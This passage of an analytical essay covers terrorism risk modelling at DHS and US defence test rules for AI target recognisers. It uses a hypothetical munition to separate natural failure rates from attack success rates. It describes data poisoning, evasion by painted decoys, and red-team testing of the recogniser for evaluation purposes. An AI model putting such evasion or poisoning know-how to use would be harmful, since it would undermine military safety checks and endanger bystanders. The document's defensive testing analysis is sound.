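The Department of Homeland Security's most ambitious attempt to calculate the risk of attacks was a model of biological terrorism, first used in 2006. The model compared the risk of terrorists using each of 28 pathogens, according to *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, a chapter in a 2008 National Research Council report on the model. The report recommended that nobody base decisions on the model until the department had corrected the model's deficiencies.

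Two years later, the National Academies found the department's response too limited. The model needed more estimates than the few relevant experts could support, and it still assigned fixed probabilities to the choices of intelligent attackers. It was so complex that only its developers, at the Battelle Memorial Institute, could run it.

The Department of Health and Human Services, one of the assessment's main intended users, had already refused to rely on it. The department buys vaccines and drugs for use after an attack, but it received only a written report of the results, without the software or the main data. Its staff wanted to group all the attacks that would leave people needing help to breathe, because the same preparations would be useful after any of them, but they could not do this with the finished results. A related assessment of chemical attacks did not state how much of the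 chemical the attackers would release. The Department of Homeland Security replied that other users were satisfied, including the Pentagon and the White House Homeland Security Council.

An official who received only R = 0.016 for the munition would have the same difficulty. If new intelligence changed a from 0.05 to 0.01, the official could not update R without knowing p and q. Even people who favour a combined figure therefore have a good reason to report its parts too.

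The 2008 chapter also describes a more informative way to present a risk, using a curve that shows the probability that losses will exceed each possible amount. For the munition, this curve would distinguish a steady low rate of wrong engagements from a small chance of several hundred at once. But according to the chapter, such a curve is much easier to construct for natural disasters and chemical accidents than for bioterrorism.

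JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Defense Department, was even more sceptical. The National Academies quote its 2009 conclusion that it is "simply not possible to validate" models that predict rare events which have never happened, and that nobody can rely on unvalidated models. JASON advised researchers to model smaller, testable parts of the problem. By this standard, testers can check p well and how a given pattern affects the recogniser, but they cannot check a before the first battle. The objection weakens once the military has recorded which of several thousand uses came under attack.

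### Comparing protective measures

The reviewers were more optimistic about officials using a single quantitative model to choose between protective measures. One measure can reduce several risks. A laboratory network that detects disease early helps after a biological attack and in an influenza pandemic, and a good emergency plan for a chemical plant helps whether a leak is accidental or deliberate. The National Academies compared this use of a model to cost-effectiveness analysis, which can find the cheapest way to reach a goal even when the benefits have no common unit.

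The reviewers also described a useful analysis. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs bridges, tunnels and airports, wanted to protect one of its structures from a bomb. A computer simulation showed that the damage could be worse than its engineers had expected. Analysts then estimated how much different combinations of reinforcement and physical security would reduce the risk, and managers chose one that fitted their budget. The reviewers doubted the wider model behind this work, which no outside experts had checked, but the simulation had corrected the engineers' estimate of the damage.

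If a second sensor on the munition would halve both p and q, it would halve R at any attack probability, so an official could judge its benefit without forecasting attacks. Suppose instead that the choice is between more snow imagery, which would cut p from 0.001 to 0.0005, and training against decoys, which would cut q from 0.30 to 0.20. The first prevents (1 − a) × 0.0005 wrong engagements per use and the second prevents a × 0.10. These are equal when a is about 0.005, so the official needs to know only whether attacks will occur in more or less than one use in 200.

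Using the model to compare options is therefore less demanding than using it to estimate the total risk. The model must still allow for an enemy who changes methods in response to the decoy training.

### The case for comparison, and the national assessments

A 2009 working paper from the Department of Homeland Security's risk office, quoted by the National Academies, concluded that "it is possible to compare terrorism risk with natural hazard risk", though it conceded that using the same scale might be a problem. The paper drew on an informal poll of risk analysts who volunteered. The poll was weak evidence that a reliable method existed, and the National Academies' reviewers saw such comparisons as a subject for research.

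The disagreement was partly about what "compare" means. The reviewers opposed an integrated analysis, which converts all risks to one measure, but encouraged a comparative analysis, which sets the risks side by side and keeps different measures where necessary.

The Department of Homeland Security's later work mostly compared risks. *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) covered 23 types of event, including earthquakes, dam failures and nuclear terrorism. For most of them, analysts gave low, best and high estimates of how many would happen per year and the harm they would do. They reported only differences that remained significant despite the uncertainty, and described their comparisons as accurate to within about a factor of ten.

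The assessment put attacks and natural disasters on a common scale of frequency, but for each type of event it kept deaths, injuries, economic costs, social displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage separate, because the analysts considered it infeasible to merge them into a single risk figure. This objection differs from the claim that attacks have no probability, and it is weaker for the munition, because all of the munition's failures are wrong engagements. The Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that the method did not model how terrorists change tactics in response to defences. Most of the results are classified, so the public cannot see how the estimates for attacks compared with those for disasters.

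Lundberg and Willis (2015), in *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, published a comparison of this kind for ten hazards, using only open sources and with funding from the department. Their estimates for the United States include these:

| Hazard | Average deaths per year | Most deaths in a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 4,000 | 300,000 to 2,000,000 |
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | 200 | 100,000 to 800,000 |
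| Earthquakes | 100 | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| Hurricanes | 40 | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| Terrorist anthrax attack | 20 | 3,000 to 20,000 |
| Terrorist bombings | 10 | 200 to 2,000 |

The average death figures for nuclear terrorism and earthquakes differ only by a factor of two. Earthquakes happen regularly, but no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so the figure of 200 for nuclear terrorism combines expert opinion about likelihood with models of the damage and data from the Second World War. The last column shows how much worse a single nuclear attack could be, which is not visible in the average.

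The average estimates for all ten hazards add up to about 4,400 deaths a year, of which terrorism accounts for about 5%. If the true figure for nuclear terrorism were ten times the estimate, terrorism's share would rise to about a third. An error of that size is quite possible, because the low and high estimates for some hazards differed by a factor of 100 or 1,000, and the estimates for terrorism were less precise than those for natural disasters. The ranges for average deaths overlapped in 26 of the 45 pairs of hazards, so for more than half the pairs it is unclear which hazard causes more deaths on average.

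Lundberg and Willis agreed with the 2010 review that the department should not reduce all its risks to one number. Willis had led the 2005 study that recommended measuring terrorism risk by expected annual consequences. These positions are compatible because an average can be a useful measure of one kind of risk without being a good way to combine several kinds.

The department produced another national assessment in 2015. RAND drew on its results, among other sources, to develop a new method for the 2018 edition of a related assessment. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to 28 threats and hazards. Each has a summary sheet with the same entries, such as average deaths per year, the most deaths in a single episode, economic damage, and how precise the estimates are. The method does not add up the entries or calculate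 a total across hazards.

The researchers based it on a procedure for ranking risks by discussion. Its designers observed that people disagree about priorities partly because they define a risk differently or lack facts, and partly because they have different values. A shared sheet can reduce the misunderstandings and leave officials to argue about values. For the munition, such a sheet could give p, q, the adversary bound, a range for a, and the worst plausible result of a shared attack on the whole fleet. Officials would still have to weigh these against each other, as they implicitly do when they set separate limits.

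The estimates used in the procedure are still weak. Willis and colleagues report large gaps in the data, especially for types of terrorist attack that have never happened. They also acknowledge that expert judgement is subjective, so a different group could follow the same steps and make different decisions, for example about which threats to include.

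## Military AI test rules: what is reported and accepted today

A US official deciding on the munition today would need evidence about both ordinary use and use under attack, because the Department of Defense requires both in its manuals on AI testing and survivability. The manuals set no numerical limit for p or q and give no formula for combining them. The department may have such a limit or formula elsewhere, since the manuals leave part of the evaluation and reporting to other documents.

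### Operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs operational and live fire testing of AI systems. In operational testing, military testers try out a system in realistic conditions. In live fire testing, they expose it to real or simulated attacks. The manual concentrates on models trained with labelled examples, such as a recogniser trained on labelled pictures of tanks and tractors. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

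Test strategies must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, precision is the share of objects classed as targets that really are targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the model finds. Suppose the munition is used 10,000 times and examines one object each time. It strikes 5,000 objects, 10 of them wrongly, and passes over 490 real tanks. Its accuracy is 95%, its precision 99.8% and its recall about 91%, while p is 10 in 10,000, or 0.001. Testers can calculate p from the same counts, but none of the three measures gives it on its own.

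The Department of Defense also requires a test set that the developers never see. It has to represent operational conditions and include unfamiliar examples that test whether the model copes with change. Rare conditions may therefore be much more common in the test set than in real use. If the images were split equally between daylight, night and snow, the recogniser would fail at a rate of 0.0028, nearly three times its p of 0.001. Testers would have to weight the results by the operational profile to recover p. The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment, which would help with the weighting.

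Each programme's own requirements set the performance levels that a trained model must reach. The munition's requirements would therefore include the limit for p, and another programme could choose a different limit.

Live fire testers must include four attack techniques: poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), evasion (misleading it with deceptive inputs, such as a painted shed), interrogation (querying it for information) and extraction (retrieving information from its data). The manual does not specify how many attempts testers must make, how skilled they must be, or what attack success rate is too high. Two teams could therefore both report that they had tested evasion, even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other spent two months.

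Testers use all this evidence to judge whether the system is effective, suitable for use, survivable and lethal. They also assess risks and quantify them "where possible". An analyst could meet these requirements by reporting R, by reporting p and q separately, or by describing some risks in words.

### Testing for survival under attack

On the same day, the department issued *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (Department of Defense, 2024), a manual on testing how well systems withstand enemy action and how well weapons work against their targets. It divides survivability into three main parts. Susceptibility is how open a system is to an enemy engagement, vulnerability is what happens to it if engaged, and recoverability is how well it recovers.

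Vulnerability resembles q because it takes the attack as given. Susceptibility is only loosely related to a, because it covers the system's ability to avoid or fend off an attack but not how often the enemy will want to attack. The manual also deals mostly with harm to the system, its users and their mission. When an enemy tricks the munition into hitting a farm, the weapon has worked mechanically and the harm falls on bystanders. Testers could still count the strike as collateral damage, which the manual asks them to consider.

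In operational tests, testers must represent the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. For the munition, these might be the attacks from the earlier example by soldiers with paint and nets, which succeed 5% of the time, and by specialists, which succeed 30% of the time. An official would learn more from both figures than from either alone. But the average q in the formula for R also depends on the share of attacks that comes from each group, and the manual contains no instruction for testers to work out that share.

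The department separates cooperative tests from adversarial ones. In a cooperative test, the testers openly try to defeat the system's protections under agreed conditions. This is the better way to find weaknesses, because the attackers do not have to discover everything for themselves. In an adversarial test, a team plays the enemy while a military unit carries out its mission, which gives a better idea of whether an enemy could exploit those weaknesses in the field. The two tests may produce very different success rates, so a report on q should state which kind of test produced it.

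For cyber attacks, the Department of Defense requires testers to record every attempt, successful or not, along with the time spent, the tools used and the level of access. A similar record for painted sheds would show how much effort it took to reach an attack success rate. Fooling the recogniser in 9 of 200 attempts would be stronger evidence that the recogniser resists attack if the team had prepared for two months than if it had prepared for two days.

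The survivability manual also calls for a different kind of threshold, which is how hostile the environment can become before the system falls below a stated likelihood of success. Suppose attacks on the munition succeed 3% of the time when the enemy repaints a fiftieth of a roof, 10% of the time with a twentieth, and 30% of the time with a tenth. An official with a limit of 0.10 on q could accept the recogniser if enemies can repaint at most a twentieth of a roof, but not if they can repaint up to a tenth.

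### Average and worst-case performance in the guidebooks

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* provides the clearest official support for separating natural failure rates from worst-case attack claims. It advises that systems with machine learning will typically need "separate characterization of average and worst-case performance". The guidebook covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. The department published it in February 2025 as an initial release that reflected testers' consensus at the time.

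Testers often measure performance under a limited number of conditions and estimate it in between, assuming it changes smoothly. This works for an aircraft, whose behaviour engineers can predict from physics except near known limits such as the speed of sound. A neural network's answers can change abruptly, so its failures may be scattered throughout the range of normal conditions. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers search for the worst cases by using each result to choose the next test. Mathematical proofs can sometimes bound the worst error. One tool verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, far smaller than a large language model.

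This advice concerns measurement, and supporters of a combined figure could accept it, because calculating R also requires separate values for p and q. Elsewhere, the Department of Defense wants testers to describe both the nature and the likelihood of worst-case performance. For safety engineering, the guidebook refers readers to MIL-STD-882E, a military standard with a table that combines the severity of a harm with its probability. So the department recommends separate tests but also uses a method that combines likelihood and harm later.

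The guidebook says that a model's worst behaviour may pose a tolerable risk if it occurs only in conditions that are rare in operation. This is reasonable for natural conditions, such as fog combined with low sun, but not for a painted pattern, because an enemy can create it deliberately.

The guidebook describes a method close to setting separate thresholds. If the limits of acceptable error are known, developers can train a model for the best average performance within those limits. Developers cannot set the limits alone, because they depend on the mission. In the guidebook's example, the makers of a chemical agent detector earn more for detecting attacks, so they would have a reason to make it so sensitive that constant false alarms made it useless. Similarly, a contract that rewarded the munition's makers only for finding tanks would encourage them to tolerate more strikes on tractors.

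The munition would probably also count as an autonomous weapon, since it selects and strikes targets without further action by an operator. US policy requires senior officials to review such weapons before formal development begins. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the reviewers check that the planned tests cover realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and are sufficient given what an unintended engagement could cause. The reviewers therefore make a single judgement about whether the evidence is adequate for both ordinary and hostile conditions.

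### Risk, trends and limited approval

Seven months later, the Department of Defense published a companion guidebook on systems that act without continuous human control. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is explicitly not a directive, advises teams to document their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. An official who followed this advice would have to write down some limit before deployment, whether for R or for p and q.

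The guidebook recommends adversarial testing, but warns that the testers' assumptions about an enemy may not match real threats. It also recommends plotting failures over time and using the trend to predict when a system will be good enough. In adversarial testing, that trend reflects only the attacks the testers tried. Suppose a red team fools three successive versions of the recogniser 40%, 20% and 10% of the time. Extrapolating the trend gives 5% for the next version. But if the team has only ever used paint, a heat source might still fool that version 25% of the time. The guidebook acknowledges that most such trend models do not account for changes in the environment, and an enemy's new method is such a change.

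Some of the other methods do not produce a failure rate. In one case the Department of Defense describes, experts examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after it had passed the required safety processes. They traced how commands and feedback moved between the people and the software, and looked for ways a command could cause harm. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. The method gives neither a probability nor a severity of harm, so an official could not put its results into R, even though they were clearly useful.

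The guidebook also proposes certifying systems for specific tasks and withholding approval where the evidence is too weak. In the earlier example, attacks on the munition succeeded 10% of the time in open country and half the time around the enemy's headquarters, so it might be approved for open country but not for the headquarters area. This would lower the average q by limiting where commanders use the weapon. The enemy could then move its decoys into open country, so testers would have to check q there again.

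### The cyber manual and the planned overhaul

The Department of War (also known as the Department of Defense) manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect on 25 February 2026. It requires testers to check whether a system meets its specified performance requirements while a team carries out realistic cyber attacks on it. A programme still has to do operational testing and survivability testing as well.

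Testing the munition against the same limit with and without an attack would take many trials. If the rate of wrong engagements had to stay below 0.001 in both cases, testers would need about 3,000 uses under attack without a failure, on top of 3,000 ordinary ones. If the limit under attack were 0.10, they would need only about 30 uses under attack without a failure. A requirement should therefore state whether its number applies under attack or only in ordinary use. The cyber manual would apply if an enemy altered the munition's software, but painted sheds belong in other tests.

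The Department of War also wants testers to measure how much an attack degrades performance. That requires separate results with and without the attack, so an official would see more than a single combined figure.

All these documents may soon change. In the *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) announced plans to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. An official would need to check for newer versions before relying on the 2024 manuals. The director also wants to combine data from separate tests and use data from every stage of a weapon's life, including the manufacturer's own tests and early use in the field.

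Combining test data can save time, but it could also produce a merged risk figure by accident. Suppose an analyst pools 3,000 random tests without a failure and 200 red-team attempts with 60 failures. The pooled failure rate is 60 in 3,200, or 1.9%. This equals R for an enemy who attacks 6.25% of uses, but only because 6.25% of the tests happened to be attacks. If the red team doubled its attempts and succeeded at the same rate, the pooled rate would rise to 3.5%, although neither the weapon nor the enemy had changed. Each test result therefore needs a label that shows whether it came from ordinary conditions or an attack. DOT&E supports planned experiments and rigorous statistics, which would prevent this mistake if analysts followed them.

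### Claims-based assurance and weaker thresholds

Organising evidence around claims is one way to keep such distinctions visible. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for US defence AI. A programme would state what must be true of a system, then gather evidence that gives sufficient confidence the system will meet its mission goals without unacceptable risks. The framework covers a system's whole life and is meant to reconcile rigorous evaluation with the Defense Department's wish to field AI quickly.

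For the munition, the top claim might be that the recogniser is acceptable for use in a particular theatre. It would rest on three claims, one about p, one about q, and one that the software in the weapon is the version the testers examined. If a new attack appeared, the official could see that it weakened the claim about q but did not affect the random test results. But organising the evidence this way does not determine the limits. Even if a programme made an orderly argument that q is below 0.50, someone would still have to decide whether 0.50 is acceptable.

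British defence has long used a similar approach. Defence Standard 00-56 describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Like the operational profile, the stated environment restricts where the argument applies.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) are more worried about the limits on acceptable risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that Cold War analyses of nuclear systems established these limits, which later shaped how other safety-critical and defence systems were evaluated. In their view, AI companies and some AI safety organisations are replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones, and using talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. They want military AI to meet the same thresholds as other defence systems.

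The criticism is aimed mainly at foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, which differ from a recogniser trained only to find military vehicles. It is still relevant to the test rules, because the 2024 manual on operational testing excluded generative AI. Walske's limits for nuclear weapons show that officials can set strict numbers for a dangerous technology, but the right numbers for a tank recogniser can't be taken from them, because a wrong strike by one munition does much less harm than a nuclear explosion.

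Department of Defense documents partly support both sides of this dispute. The department advises teams to write down the risk they will tolerate, which would make it easier to notice if a limit weakened. In its annual report, DOT&E says it wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the barriers between traditional test stages so that weapons reach the field sooner. Merging the stages need not weaken the limit, because 3,000 suitable tests are equally informative whoever runs them. But if a deadline cut the number to 300, failure-free tests would support a limit of only 0.01 on p, ten times weaker than 0.001. A written requirement for 0.001 at 95% confidence would expose that change.

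### A sample acceptance statement

The table illustrates what an acceptance statement with two thresholds could contain for an improved version of the recogniser. It does not reproduce any existing rule, and the limits and test results are invented.

| Item | Ordinary use | Use under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | p is below 0.001 | q is below 0.10 for every attacker within the bound |
| Conditions | Operational profile: 70% clear daylight, 25% night, 5% snow | Adversary bound: an enemy who has studied a captured munition, can repaint a tenth of any surface and can place heat sources, but cannot alter the software or training data |
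| Test effort | 3,000 random tests | 200 attempts in different scenes by six specialists, who knew the model completely and had 60 days |
| Wrong engagements | 0 | 9 |
| Confidence | 95% that p is below 0.001 | 95% that this team's success rate is below 0.08, with no percentage for better teams |
| Limit | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Decision | Pass | Pass, if independent reviewers judge that the team was strong enough |

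The two decisions rest on different kinds of evidence. The random tests support the claim about p statistically if they match the profile. The claim about q depends on a judgement that raising this team's 0.08 to 0.10 covers every attacker. A proof could replace part of that judgement only if it covered changes as large as a repainted roof.

The statement also needs to set a minimum level of usefulness, such as the recogniser finding at least 90% of real targets. Otherwise, a munition that almost never strikes could pass.

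The acceptance would lapse, pending new tests, if any of these things happened:

- The makers change the network, including by compressing it to run on different hardware.
- The mix of conditions moves outside the profile, for example because more than 5% of uses take place over snow.
- The enemy gains something the bound excludes, such as access to the training data.
- Anyone discovers a method of attack within the bound that succeeds more than 10% of the time.
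- The munition makes two wrong engagements in its first 100 uses.

Some of these conditions follow existing requirements. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model, and requires a plan to monitor for changes in the design or environment that may call for new tests. The condition about snow is strict because if the share of uses over snow rose from 5% to 10% and the share in daylight fell to 65%, p would be about 0.0013, above the limit.

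The last condition would rarely cause a false alarm. If p were 0.001 and nobody attacked, two or more wrong engagements would happen by chance in about one of every 200 periods of 100 uses. If they did happen, investigators would have to find out whether an enemy was responsible. Otherwise, an undetected attack would look like a high natural failure rate, and the makers might collect more snow imagery instead of studying painted roofs.

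The official could keep the separate limits and add the break-even attack probability, which is about 9% at these limits if R must stay below 0.01. In a theatre where analysts expected attacks on a fifth of uses, R could reach about 0.021. The official might then keep the munition out of that theatre, even though it had passed both tests.
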